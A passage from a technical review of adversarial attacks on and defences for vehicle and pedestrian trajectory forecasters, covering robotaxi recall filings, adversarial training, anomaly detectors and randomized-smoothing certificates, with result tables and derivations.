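Companies write these reports, often after long discussions with the regulator. NHTSA suggested that Cruise file the 2022 report. In 2024, Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but filed to close the investigation. Zoox had argued that neither of its braking problems was a defect. Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2024 both left the form's cause field as "not reported", although each cited wrong prediction elsewhere in the form. None of the filings gives a forecast error or explains how the forecaster works, so "predicted" could refer to a neural network, a tracker or a fixed rule.

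The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor measure of severity, because a company normally recalls every vehicle that ran the faulty software.

| Recall | Vehicles covered | Related collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2022 | 80 | 1 |
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | 1 |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | 2 |
| Cruise, August 2024 | 1,194 | 8 (company) or 10 (NHTSA) |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | 1 |

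Waymo's recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A fleet that size will encounter unusual situations more often than a smaller one, so recalls could become more frequent even if the software improves.

Many forecasting failures never appear in public records. Wrong forecasts that cause no crash seldom lead to a recall, and even some crashes escape the federal reporting order, as one of the four Zoox collisions did. Faults can also persist after a company says it has fixed them. Waymo reported finishing its school-bus update on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA later identified happened after that date. Nobody outside the companies has published a comparable check on the forecasting fixes.

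### No public record of an attack

No company or regulator reported a deliberate attack on a forecaster in any of these cases. Attacks could still have gone unrecorded, because a failed one would leave no crash to report and a successful one might look like bad driving. If the driver in the 2022 left-turn crash had used the turning lane on purpose to mislead the Cruise car, the recall report would probably read much the same. Someone could copy such a manoeuvre from a published filing without knowing anything about the model, although the company will often have changed the software by then.

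## Experiments with robust training, filtering and detection

A robotaxi company can update its software after a crash to correct the wrong forecast, but a defence against attacks has to work on trajectory histories that nobody has recorded yet, against an attacker who may know how the defence works. The value of a reported improvement therefore depends on whether the attacker adapted to the defence, whether the researchers tried attacks it was not built for, how much the defence reduced prediction accuracy in ordinary traffic, and whether they tested its effect on driving.

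### Smoothing the history

Zhang and colleagues built their 2022 defences on the uneven acceleration they saw in attacked histories:

- Augmentation adds random changes to some training histories, within the physical limits of the search attack, so that the model gets used to uneven motion.
- Smoothing replaces each position with an average of its neighbours, both in training and in use.
- Detection smooths only the histories that look suspicious, and needs no retraining.

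In the constant-velocity example, PGD pushed the last two positions 0.2 metres in opposite directions, and the forecast ended 5 metres off. Averaging each position with its immediate neighbours cancels those two shifts and removes the error. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can move the last two positions 0.2 metres left and the one before them 0.2 metres right, and the forecast ends 1.8 metres off. Smoothing still helps against this attacker, but much less than a test with the original attack would suggest.

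Zhang and colleagues ran the attack through the smoother so that the attacker could account for it. On Apolloscape, augmentation and smoothing together cut the error under attack by 26% on average and raised the error without an attack by 11%. Augmentation worked best on Trajectron++, where it cut the error under attack by 24%, and smoothing worked best on FQA, which relies on the last two positions. Without a defense, the attack more than tripled ADE on this dataset, so a 26% cut would leave ADE at about 2.5 times its value without an attack.

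In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) reran these defences on AgentFormer with nuScenes data and a 1-metre bound. They augmented the training data with attacked histories instead of random changes. The table compares the changes in error, with the second pair of columns calculated from their published ADE.

| Defence | Attacked error, Zhang and colleagues | Clean error, Zhang and colleagues | Attacked error, Cao and colleagues | Clean error, Cao and colleagues |
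|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% | −23% | +15% |
| Smoothing every history, no retraining | −13% | +28% | −13% | +30% |
| Smoothing only suspicious histories | −12% | +6% | −11% | +9% |

The results agree closely despite the different model and dataset, so they are probably fair estimates of what simple filtering can do. Smoothing without retraining reduces accuracy in ordinary traffic too much to be worthwhile, because the model receives histories unlike those it was trained on.

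The only evidence of how the defences affect driving is one calculated example, in which a fake lane change would have made Apollo's planner brake at 12 m/s². Retraining with the defences reduced the average sideways error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the braking to 6 m/s², which is still an emergency stop in response to a car that never left its lane.

### What a 27% false alarm rate means

The detector flags a history if the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. It caught 88% of attacked histories and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones.

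Suppose one trajectory in a million is an attack. Among a million trajectories, the detector has an 88% chance of catching the attack, and it also flags about 270,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged trajectory is an attack is

$$\frac{0.88\times 10^{-6}}{0.88\times 10^{-6}+0.27\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx\frac{1}{307{,}000}$$

The real rate of attacks is unknown, and one in a million is only an illustration. But even if one trajectory in a thousand were an attack, more than 99% of flagged trajectories would be harmless. If one in a million were an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.0001% for half of the alarms to be real.

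The effect of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to them. Zhang and colleagues only smooth the flagged history, so their false alarms lead only to the 6% rise in clean error. A vehicle that braked or called for help at each alarm could hardly drive, because with 20 other vehicles in view it would be responding to five or six false alarms at any moment.

An attacker can also aim for smooth acceleration. SA-Attack, from Yin and colleagues, produces gentle acceleration and gradual steering, which would probably keep the variance low. The attack from Fan and colleagues goes further because it is trained to evade a network that is in effect a detector.

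### Why training on attacks is harder for forecasts than for images

In adversarial training, each step of training first looks for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta}\ \text{error}(X+\delta,\,Y;\,\theta)$$

Researchers have used adversarial training with image classifiers for years. Zhang and colleagues decided against it for forecasters because of the computation it requires and because a model trained against one attack goal may not resist another. Cao, Xu and colleagues tried the standard version on AgentFormer. With a 1-metre bound, it cut the ADE under attack by 21%, from 8.57 to 6.81 metres, but raised the clean ADE by 38%, from 1.86 to 2.56 metres. It was less effective than augmentation with smoothing and raised the clean error more than twice as much.

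Many forecasters choose at random among several futures, which makes adversarial training difficult. AgentFormer, for example, draws a random code from a distribution that depends on the history, and each code gives a different path. The gradient that guides the attack changes with every draw, so the attacks found during training are weak and the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

Robust training also has a less clear target in trajectory prediction than in classification. An altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and an attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the predicted label. A forecast has no such categories, so an attack can shift it any distance in any direction.

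Training on extreme examples can also teach a forecaster to ignore the history. Cao, Xu and colleagues showed this effect in a model that completes handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. The model completed the digits correctly when trained on clean images. When they added adversarial noise to the quarter during training, the model learned to ignore the quarter and drew the same digits whatever the input. A forecaster that discounts noisy histories in this way will also do worse on normal traffic.

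Finally, perturbing the input may change the correct forecast. Adversarial training pairs the altered history with the recorded future, so a car that drifts half a metre to the left and then goes straight on becomes an example of a drift that doesn't signal a lane change. A driver starting a real lane change at 0.9 m/s has also moved about half a metre sideways after half a second. Training against fake lane changes might therefore make a forecaster slower to recognise real ones, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more conflicts. This would barely affect clean ADE, because most cars in most recordings stay in their lane. None of the training studies below reports errors for real lane changes separately.

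### Three changes to adversarial training

Cao, Xu and colleagues changed the standard method in three ways. Their deterministic attack replaces the random code with the mean of its distribution, so every search follows the same path through the model. They then added two terms to the training objective:

$$L(X+\delta,\,Y)+L(X,\,Y)+0.1\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert$$

Here $L$ is the model's usual training loss and $f$ is the part of the network that summarises the history. The second term keeps the model learning from clean data, and the third keeps its summary of an altered history close to its summary of the original.

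The third change added realistic driving to the training data. A kinematic bicycle model pushes each vehicle forwards, backwards, left or right, keeps it away from others and limits how far it strays. In the separate AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues found that this kind of augmentation alone reduced AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 to 1.69 metres.

Cao, Xu and colleagues added the changes one at a time to a smaller AgentFormer without a map to measure the effect of each. The table gives ADE in metres for the best of five forecasts, with models trained and attacked at a 1-metre bound.

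| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| With the deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Plus the term on the summary | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Plus the term on clean data | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| Plus realistic augmentation | 2.11 | 3.82 |

The deterministic attack accounts for most of the gain in robustness. The other changes mainly recover clean accuracy, to within 3% of the original. For the full AgentFormer, the complete method cut ADE under attack by 46% at a 0.5-metre bound and by 67% at a 1-metre bound, while raising clean ADE by 3% and 5% respectively.

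These gains are largest against an unrealistic attacker. The attack had a distance limit but no limits on speed, acceleration or steering, and it was the same kind of attack as the one used in training. When Cao, Xu and colleagues ran the search attack with its physical limits, the undefended AgentFormer's ADE at the 1-metre bound reached 3.34 metres instead of 8.57. Their method cut this by 34%, to 2.21 metres, and cut ADE by 18% at the 0.5-metre bound. It still beat every other defence they compared, with the same increase in error on clean data.

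They also connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples many paths and replans as the scene unfolds. Under an attack on consecutive forecasts, the ego vehicle collided in 10 cases when it used the ordinary model and in none when it used the robust one. This is the best evidence in this section that a training defence makes driving safer. However, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and they don't report how many scenes they tested. A planner test without an attack would have helped check whether the robust model misses conflicts that the ordinary one predicts.

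### Teaching the model what a driver intends

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addressed the missing labels. Its model compresses each scene into a short code with three parts. The first describes whether the car is going forward, left or right. The second describes its time headway, which is how many seconds after the car ahead it passes the same point. The third holds all other information in the code.

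Training then works as follows:

1. PGD alters one vehicle's history by up to 1 metre, and the forecaster predicts its path.
2. If the error exceeds a threshold, the example counts as a successful attack, and the model trains on it with the recorded future as the right answer.
3. Where the recording makes the driver's intention or headway clear, the model also learns to get that part of the code right.
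4. If the attack made the model mistake one direction for another, that correction gets more weight.

The direction thus serves the same purpose as a label in image training. The researchers built the method on LaneGCN's map and motion encoder and compared it with the original model and standard adversarial training. Each cell shows clean ADE, then ADE under an attack that maximises it, both in metres. For the adversarially trained models, the attacked figures are averages over versions trained on different attacks.

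| Training | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.43 / 5.17 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.78 / 3.93 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.87 / 3.68 |
| Semantics-guided | 1.75 / 3.51 | 1.20 / 2.67 | 1.87 / 2.90 |
| Semantics-guided, blended with clean scenes | 1.64 / 3.73 | 1.07 / 3.33 | 1.86 / 3.17 |

Jiao and colleagues report that their method cut errors under attack by 32% to 73%. The 73% cut was for sideways attacks on Apolloscape, where the error fell from 1.54 to 0.41 metres. The lower end of the range should be 26%, the fall in average displacement error on Apolloscape.

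Clean error rose much more than in Cao, Xu and colleagues' experiments, with clean ADE up 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. An increase of about half in ordinary traffic would be hard to justify as a precaution against rare attacks. The blended version allows a fairer comparison with standard adversarial training because their clean errors are almost equal. In that comparison, the semantic code reduced attacked ADE by 2%, 9% and 14% on the three datasets, and by 13%, 14% and 56% for attacks that shift the forecast along the road.

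Jiao and colleagues tested robustness to unseen attacks more thoroughly than the other training studies by training on one kind of attack and testing on the rest. Training on sideways attacks alone reduced the error from attacks along the road from 3.59 to 3.01 metres with standard adversarial training, and from 3.78 to 2.52 metres with their method. Training on attacks along the road gave the broadest protection. With standard adversarial training, it protected better against the ADE attack (3.33 metres) than training on that attack did (3.76 metres).

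However, all of these attacks used PGD with the same 1-metre bound and differed only in the error they targeted. The bound limited only distance, and Argoverse positions are 0.1 seconds apart, so many of the altered histories were probably impossible to drive. The researchers did not test a control-based attack or connect the forecaster to a planner.

### Training on paths that no car could drive

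In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues trained one copy of AgentFormer on the search attack and another on their own control-based attack, then attacked both. About 10% of the search attack's paths broke the curvature limit.

| AgentFormer trained on | ADE, search attack (m) | ADE, AdvDO (m) | Miss rate, clean | Off-road rate, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.34 | 3.39 | 28.2% | 4.7% |
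| Search attack | 2.72 | 2.81 | 37.8% | 10.2% |
| AdvDO | 2.42 | 2.54 | 35.1% | 8.1% |

Training on AdvDO protected better against AdvDO and worsened normal forecasts less. The paper's introduction reports a 54% gain in robustness, which is the share of the attack's added error that this training removed (0.85 of 1.56 metres).

Cao and colleagues suggest that training on the search attack worked less well because the attack's paths were unrealistic. This training did more harm to forecasts from clean inputs, which supports their explanation. But the search attack was also weaker, and training on weak attacks generally gives weak protection. Training on a strong attack with undrivable paths would have separated the two explanations.

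The first column is more troubling because both trained models, including the one trained on the search attack, did worse against that attack than the untrained model. Ordinary adversarial training harmed the forecasts so much that it was worthwhile only against the strongest attack. Cao, Xu and colleagues saw the same problem with standard adversarial training at the 1-metre bound, where AgentFormer's ADE under the search attack rose from 3.34 to 3.52 metres. Their own method avoided this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it.

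### Detectors that use the whole scene

Acceleration is only one clue that a history is false. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, built two detectors that also use the map and the surrounding vehicles. The first uses a network trained on labelled normal and attacked histories to give normal scenes similar internal representations and attacked scenes different ones. The second is trained only on normal driving. It compresses each scene into a code for intention, headway and other features, reconstructs the history from the code, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor.

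Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random attacked history as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the results on Argoverse 1.

| Detector | Needs attacked examples | Attacks that maximise ADE | Sideways attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration only | Yes | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Learned from labelled examples | Yes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
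| Reconstruction | No | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The acceleration detector, modelled on the weaker of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors, did little better than guessing on one type of attack. The sampling rate may be part of the reason. A random error of 1 centimetre in each position causes an error of about 2.4 m/s² in acceleration at Argoverse's ten positions a second, but only 0.1 m/s² at two a second. Normal histories in Argoverse may therefore look as uneven as attacked ones.

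When Jiao and colleagues trained the labelled detector on sideways attacks and tested it on attacks that maximise ADE, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. A simpler detector using the same scene features scored 0.60. The labelled detector therefore generalised fairly well, but again only between attacks made with the same method. The attacks were designed only to mislead the forecaster, not to evade the detector.

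False alarms remain a problem. Based on the published scores, about 82% of the labelled detector's alarms were correct when it caught 80% of the ADE attacks. But the scores of the weakest detectors suggest that attacks made up between a quarter and a third of the test set, in which case the detector raised false alarms on roughly 6% to 9% of normal cases. If only one case in a million on the road were an attack, that rate would produce 60,000 to 90,000 false alarms for each attack.

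### Newer defences, and attacks they have not faced

Several later defences are designed to make the forecaster rely on the parts of the scene that cause a road user's behaviour. *CaDeT*, a 2024 forecaster, separates these causal features from ones that merely tend to occur alongside them, and varies the latter during training. *Curb Your Attention* uses a network that infers which neighbours influence one another and filters out the rest. Filtering should help if an attacker uses an irrelevant vehicle, but it would let through the attacking vehicle's own history, which is relevant to that vehicle's forecast. Both projects address changes in traffic conditions or irrelevant neighbours, not attackers who adapt to the model.

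In a 2025 review, Yan and Yin also list a defence based on causal inference, and argue that researchers concentrate too much on white-box attacks when most driving systems reveal only their outputs. A white-box test is still the right starting point, because a defence that withstands it should also withstand an attacker who knows less. The exception is a defence that appears strong because it makes the gradients unreliable, as AgentFormer's random sampling did. An attack that uses no gradients can expose this, and *DTP-Attack* needs only a yes or no for each attempt. Neither Cao, Xu and colleagues nor Jiao, Liu and colleagues tested their trained models with a gradient-free attack.

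Retraining on bent roads and on forecast collisions between pedestrians also reduced those failures, but many remained. The 2026 work has moved towards averaging forecasts over many noisy copies of the history, which Schumann and colleagues found improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues argue that defences without a guarantee often fail against more sophisticated, targeted attacks. The experiments above give some support to that view, but no attack has yet broken Cao, Xu and colleagues' trained model.

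## Mathematical guarantees from randomized smoothing

The forecaster that Cao, Xu and colleagues trained could still fail against an attacker with a better search method. A certificate is a proof that the output stays within a stated region for any change to the input smaller than a radius $R$, no matter how the attacker found the change. Exact methods of proving this are too slow for networks of ordinary size, so researchers have turned to randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and combines the outputs. The proof does not depend on the model's internal structure. It applies only to the combined output, so a vehicle would have to use the smoothed model.

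### How the noise produces a bound

Let $f(X)$ be one coordinate of the forecast from the history $X$, such as how far to the left a car will be at the end. The smoothed forecast is the median of many model runs, each with independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every number in the history. If an attacker changes the history by $\delta$, with a total size of at most $R$, the certificate has to limit how far the median can move.

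Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, worked out the median version for object detectors. Write $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The argument runs as follows:

1. Noisy copies of the altered history overlap with noisy copies of the original. If copies of the original land in some set of histories with probability $p$, copies of the altered one land there with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$. The worst case is a set with a flat edge at right angles to the attacker's change, because then the whole change pushes copies over the edge.
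2. Choose a value $U$ that the noisy forecasts from the original history stay at or below with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$.
3. After the attack, that probability is still at least $\Phi(R/\sigma-R/\sigma)=\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$.
4. At least half of the forecasts are therefore still at or below $U$, so the new median cannot be above $U$.

The same argument from the other side gives a lower limit. With $q_p(X)$ for the value that a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts from the original history fall below,

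$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\;\le\;\text{median of } f(X+\delta+\varepsilon)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

With $R$ = 0.1 metres, the limits are about the 31st and 69th percentiles for $\sigma$ = 0.2 metres and the 11th and 89th for $\sigma$ = 0.08 metres. More noise brings the percentiles closer to the median but blurs the history and makes the forecast less accurate.

An older version of the method takes the mean of the noisy forecasts. One extreme output can shift a mean a long way, so the proof requires all outputs to lie within a fixed range. If that range is 10 metres wide and the mean is at its centre, the bound for $R/\sigma$ = 0.5 is 1.9 metres either side, even if all the noisy forecasts agree to within a few centimetres. In that case, the median bound would also be a few centimetres.

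Smoothing makes a model more robust only where the model reacts unevenly, with large jumps for particular small changes, because the noise averages those jumps away. It does not help in the constant-velocity example, where a six-second forecast moves 13 metres for each metre of sideways shift in the last position, and 12 metres the other way for the position before. With 0.2 metres of noise, the forecasts have a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{13^2+12^2}$, or 3.5 metres, and the certified range for a total input change of 0.1 metres extends 1.8 metres either side of the median. An attacker making the same change can move the original forecast by $0.1\sqrt{13^2+12^2}$, which is also 1.8 metres. The certificate is exact, but the smoothed forecast can be moved as far as the original.

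### What a radius of 0.1 metres covers

In all of these proofs, $R$ limits the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With a radius of 0.1 metres, an attacker can move one position by the full 0.1 metres, or all eight positions of a history by $0.1/\sqrt8$, or 0.035, metres each. The 1-metre bound in the search attack applies to each position separately, so over eight positions it allows a change with an L2 norm of up to 2.8 metres, 28 times the certified radius.

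Some successful attacks on pedestrian forecasters are about the size of this radius. Saadatnejad and colleagues' collision attack on D-Pool shifted each position by about 4 centimetres on average. Over nine positions, that gives an L2 norm of at least 0.12 metres, just outside the radius.

### Certified boxes for pedestrian forecasts

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025) were the first to certify trajectory forecasters, in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. They smoothed four pedestrian models, using 100 noisy copies of each input, and tested them on a benchmark of crowd recordings. Each forecast uses nine positions to predict the next 4.8 seconds. They used a radius of 0.1 metres, measured over one person's whole history, so the guarantee covers a uniform shift of all nine positions by up to 0.033 metres.

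The certificate gives a box around each predicted position. The table shows the FDE in metres, the largest FDE possible inside the box, and the share of cases in which a neighbour's real position lies inside the certified boxes.

| Forecaster | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified worst-case FDE | Neighbour inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force (hand-written rules) | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 46% |
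| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by between 1% and 8%, but no input change within the radius can push the smoothed EqMotion's average FDE above 2.07 metres. The half-diagonal of its final box is about 1 metre at that accuracy. A constant-velocity model would be worse, since a total change of 0.1 metres can move its 4.8-second forecast by 1.8 metres. People stood inside the boxes in about half of the cases, so the certificate often cannot rule out a collision.

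The median gave considerably smaller boxes than the mean. To use the mean, Bahari and colleagues had to record the largest and smallest forecasts on the training data and clip any forecast outside that range.

Much of the accuracy comes from a denoiser, a small network that removes noise from each copy before the forecaster receives it. The proof holds for any function, so it covers the two networks together. When the researchers tuned the noise so that EqMotion's FDE was 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the half-diagonal of the box from 1.20 to 0.78 metres, and at an FDE of 1.4 metres, from 0.80 to 0.57. The type of denoiser may matter less than whether one is used. The researchers' denoiser, trained as a diffusion model, reduced noise of 0.24 metres to 0.14, and the Wiener filter, a standard statistical filter, reduced it to 0.16.

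The half-diagonal of the boxes grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres when everyone's history could be wrong, instead of one person's. A version of EqMotion with 20 forecasts had a half-diagonal of 0.64 metres and a certified worst-case FDE of 1.38, but those figures describe whichever of the 20 paths had the lowest certified error. A vehicle can't identify that path because doing so requires knowing the true future.

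The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* compares the guarantee with an attack. On a subset of the data, PGD with a total change of at most 0.1 metres raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, while the certified worst case for the smoothed model was 1.87 metres. The researchers argue that these figures are similar but only the certified one is guaranteed, since a stronger attack might push the original model past 1.73. They don't report the smoothed model's error under the same attack, which would have shown how much smoothing improves robustness. The smoothed model's true worst case is probably well below 1.87. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed object detector, its recall fell by only 1.1%, far less than their certificate allowed for.

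The published boxes are also estimates, because the code in the 2024 version of the paper takes the plain percentiles of 100 noisy forecasts. The 69th of 100 sorted values lies below the true 69th percentile about half the time. To be 95% sure of reaching that percentile, a developer would have to use about the 78th value. Chiang and colleagues make such a correction, with 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence. The pedestrian method would need larger boxes or many more copies to do the same. Some increase in copies could be practical, because running 100 in parallel on one graphics card took 0.1 seconds, against 0.07 for a single forecast.

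In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, position noise of size 0.2 raised the collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and adding the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%. This is encouraging evidence for the denoiser but little evidence about the certificate, because the robot didn't use the certificate to make decisions.

### Certifying a safety distance

*TrajRS* (2026), the pedestrian method from Zhang and colleagues, certifies a yes-or-no question instead of a box: whether the forecast is within a safety distance $s$ of the true future. The researchers add noise to the histories of everyone in the scene and count how often the answer is yes. If the true probability is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

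$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This reverses the first step of the median argument, because $R$ is the change at which the probability could drop to one half. The method computes $p$ as a lower confidence limit from the samples, so it includes the correction for sampling error that the pedestrian boxes lack.

It has two versions. The first checks whether the best of 20 forecasts is close enough. The second checks whether all of them are, which in practice means at least 99% of the forecasts from a noisy copy. The second matters more for a planner, which cannot identify the good path among the 20.

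The best-forecast experiments tested four models on ETH/UCY with a safety distance of 2 metres and noise of up to 1 metre per coordinate. Smoothing barely changed Trajectron++'s ADE, which went from 0.29 metres to between 0.26 and 0.28, but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to as much as 0.59. AgentFormer's ADE halved at the lowest noise level, from 0.28 to 0.14. That gain may have little to do with robustness. The smoothed model pools the forecasts from 10,000 noisy copies of the input, groups them into 20 clusters and is scored on the best cluster centre, so its 20 candidates probably cover the possible futures better than 20 random draws. Up to the largest radius the sampling allows, the share of cases the method could certify was higher than the share in which the original models withstood PGD.

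For all forecasts, the paper gives radii for individual cases. In one scene, Trajectron++ and MID each had a radius of 0.73 metres at every safety distance from 2 to 5 metres. This is the largest possible radius with 1,000 copies and 0.3 metres of noise, so it cannot distinguish the two models. AgentFormer had no certificate at a safety distance of 2 metres and a radius of 0.25 metres at 3 metres.

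The paper's definition lets each person's history change by up to the radius, but the theorem limits the total change across everybody. In a scene with ten people, a radius of 0.73 metres therefore covers a change of 0.23 metres to each history, or 0.08 metres to each position.

The guarantee is also weaker than the name suggests, in three ways:

- It keeps the chance that a noisy copy gives a safe forecast at one half or more. It does not prove that the single forecast the system reports is safe.
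- An ADE of 2 metres is a loose standard. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb, and two seconds later the pedestrian steps out at 1.4 m/s. By the end of the 4.8 seconds the pedestrian is 3.9 metres into the road, but the ADE is only 1.3 metres, so the forecast counts as safe.
- Computing the certificate takes the true future. It can grade a model on recordings, but a vehicle cannot compute it while driving. The median box has no such problem.

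TrajPAC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, tests the original model instead of a smoothed one. It fits a simple linear model to the forecaster's behaviour around one history, then checks the linear model. The result is probabilistic, and according to Bahari and colleagues, TrajPAC's experiments often needed more than 30,000 samples.

### Attacked error on cars, without a certificate

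Certificates are rarer for car forecasters, and the widest test of smoothing on them provides none. In that test, Schumann and colleagues (2026) averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input and measured ADE under attack. They used their 2025 control-based attack, which keeps paths drivable and limits how far each position may move. For smoothing, they added noise either to the positions or to the controls (acceleration and steering), from which a vehicle model rebuilt the path. The table gives ADE in metres, with noise equivalent to 0.25 metres unless otherwise noted.

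| Forecaster and data | Noise on | Clean | 0.25 m bound | 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | Positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | Controls | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| | Controls, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| | Controls, 1 m | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
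| | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, simulator turns | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, simulator turns | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | Controls | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

The largest gain was on the roundabouts, where Trajectron++'s attacked error fell from 4.99 to 0.49 metres when the researchers used noise in training as well, but its clean error more than tripled, from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. The researchers describe the loss of clean accuracy as at most marginal, which is true of the best settings for the other three combinations. On the simulator turns, the setting they recommend for Trajectron++ reduced attacked error by only 1% to 4%.

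A poor choice of noise made predictions much less accurate. Noise on the controls equivalent to 1 metre doubled Trajectron++'s error under attack on the roundabouts to 10.6 metres. Noise on the positions more than doubled ADAPT's error there, with or without an attack. Each model has a noise setting that helped against every attack in the study, but the setting differs between models, so a developer would have to search for it again after changing the model.

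Part of the roundabout result may reflect Trajectron++ learning to handle rebuilt histories rather than to resist attack. The attack rebuilds histories with a vehicle model, which may be why Trajectron++ fails there, and training with noise on the controls also uses rebuilt histories.

The paper does not specify whether the attacker knew about the smoothing, but there is some evidence that it did not. With 1 metre of noise on the positions, ADAPT's error on the simulator turns was 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 under the 1-metre attack. An attacker optimising against the smoothed model could have done better by leaving the history unchanged. In the last row of the table, the 1-metre attack did less damage than the 0.25-metre one, although every 0.25-metre alteration is also allowed under the larger bound. The attack was therefore either aimed at the original model or badly optimised,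 and the attacked errors in the table are probably too low.

### Two futures averaged into one

Averaging also works poorly when a driver might do one of two things. If half of the noisy forecasts have an oncoming car turning left and half have it waiting, their average puts the car part-way through the turn, which neither group predicts. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sorting the noisy forecasts into clusters, discarding the extremes in each, averaging the rest, and giving each cluster a probability equal to its share of the forecasts. The certificate is a set of boxes, one per cluster, and a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed forecast falls in one of them.

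The test used 200 left turns from the driving simulator and the forecaster TrajFlow. The ego vehicle went ahead whenever the forecast gave at least a 95% chance that the other driver would wait. With the clustered version, the other driver had actually turned in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for averaging with the extremes removed. The clustered version was more cautious because it kept the second possibility in its forecast. The comparison does not include the unsmoothed forecaster or how often the ego vehicle waited unnecessarily.

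The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in distance to the "groundtruth distribution". The experiment measured distance to the original model's own noisy forecasts, so it shows that clustering preserves the model's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

This method's radius $R$ limits the combined change in the input's nine accelerations and nine curvatures, rather than a distance in metres. One advantage is that small changes to these controls are roughly feasible for a car, whereas most small changes to positions 0.1 seconds apart are not. But using controls makes the radius hard to compare with attack bounds. Figueiredo and colleagues show how to convert the radius to a separate limit on each input, which for 18 inputs means dividing it by about 4.2. They also note that the probability bounds can weaken as the number of clusters grows, which would affect a busy junction more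 than a straight road.

### Attacks outside the certificates

The attacks that cause the largest errors on cars are much bigger than any certified box allows for. A 1-metre shift at each of four positions has a total Euclidean size of 2 metres. To certify it between the 31st and 69th percentiles, a developer would need 4 metres of noise on every coordinate. That is more than the width of a lane, so the forecaster could not tell which lane the car was in. *TrajRS* can certify radii of about 3 metres with 1 metre of noise, but only for its weaker guarantee.

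A larger certified radius is not always better. Like adversarial training, it could make a forecaster slower to recognise real lane changes, and no choice of $\sigma$ avoids this problem.

Perception errors can also exceed the radius. In the cardboard experiments, the detected position of a parked car often moved by several decimetres, so one bad detection may push the input outside a 0.1-metre radius. Chiang and colleagues certified object detectors directly, but smoothing reduced average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 48.7% to 32.0%. The guaranteed average precision was only 4.2%.

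These proofs also assume a fixed map. They add noise only to the histories, so they don't cover a false bend or a few altered pixels in the map input. Adding noise to the pixels of a map image could extend the same kind of proof to it, but none of these papers does this.

A smoothing certificate does not protect against poisoned training data, because it describes the model after training. If the poisoning makes a braking car the trigger for a planted forecast, a scene with that car is far outside the certified radius around a normal scene. A certificate for a scene that already contains the trigger would show only that small changes do not disturb the planted forecast. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes how to adapt randomized smoothing to poisoning, but for classifiers.

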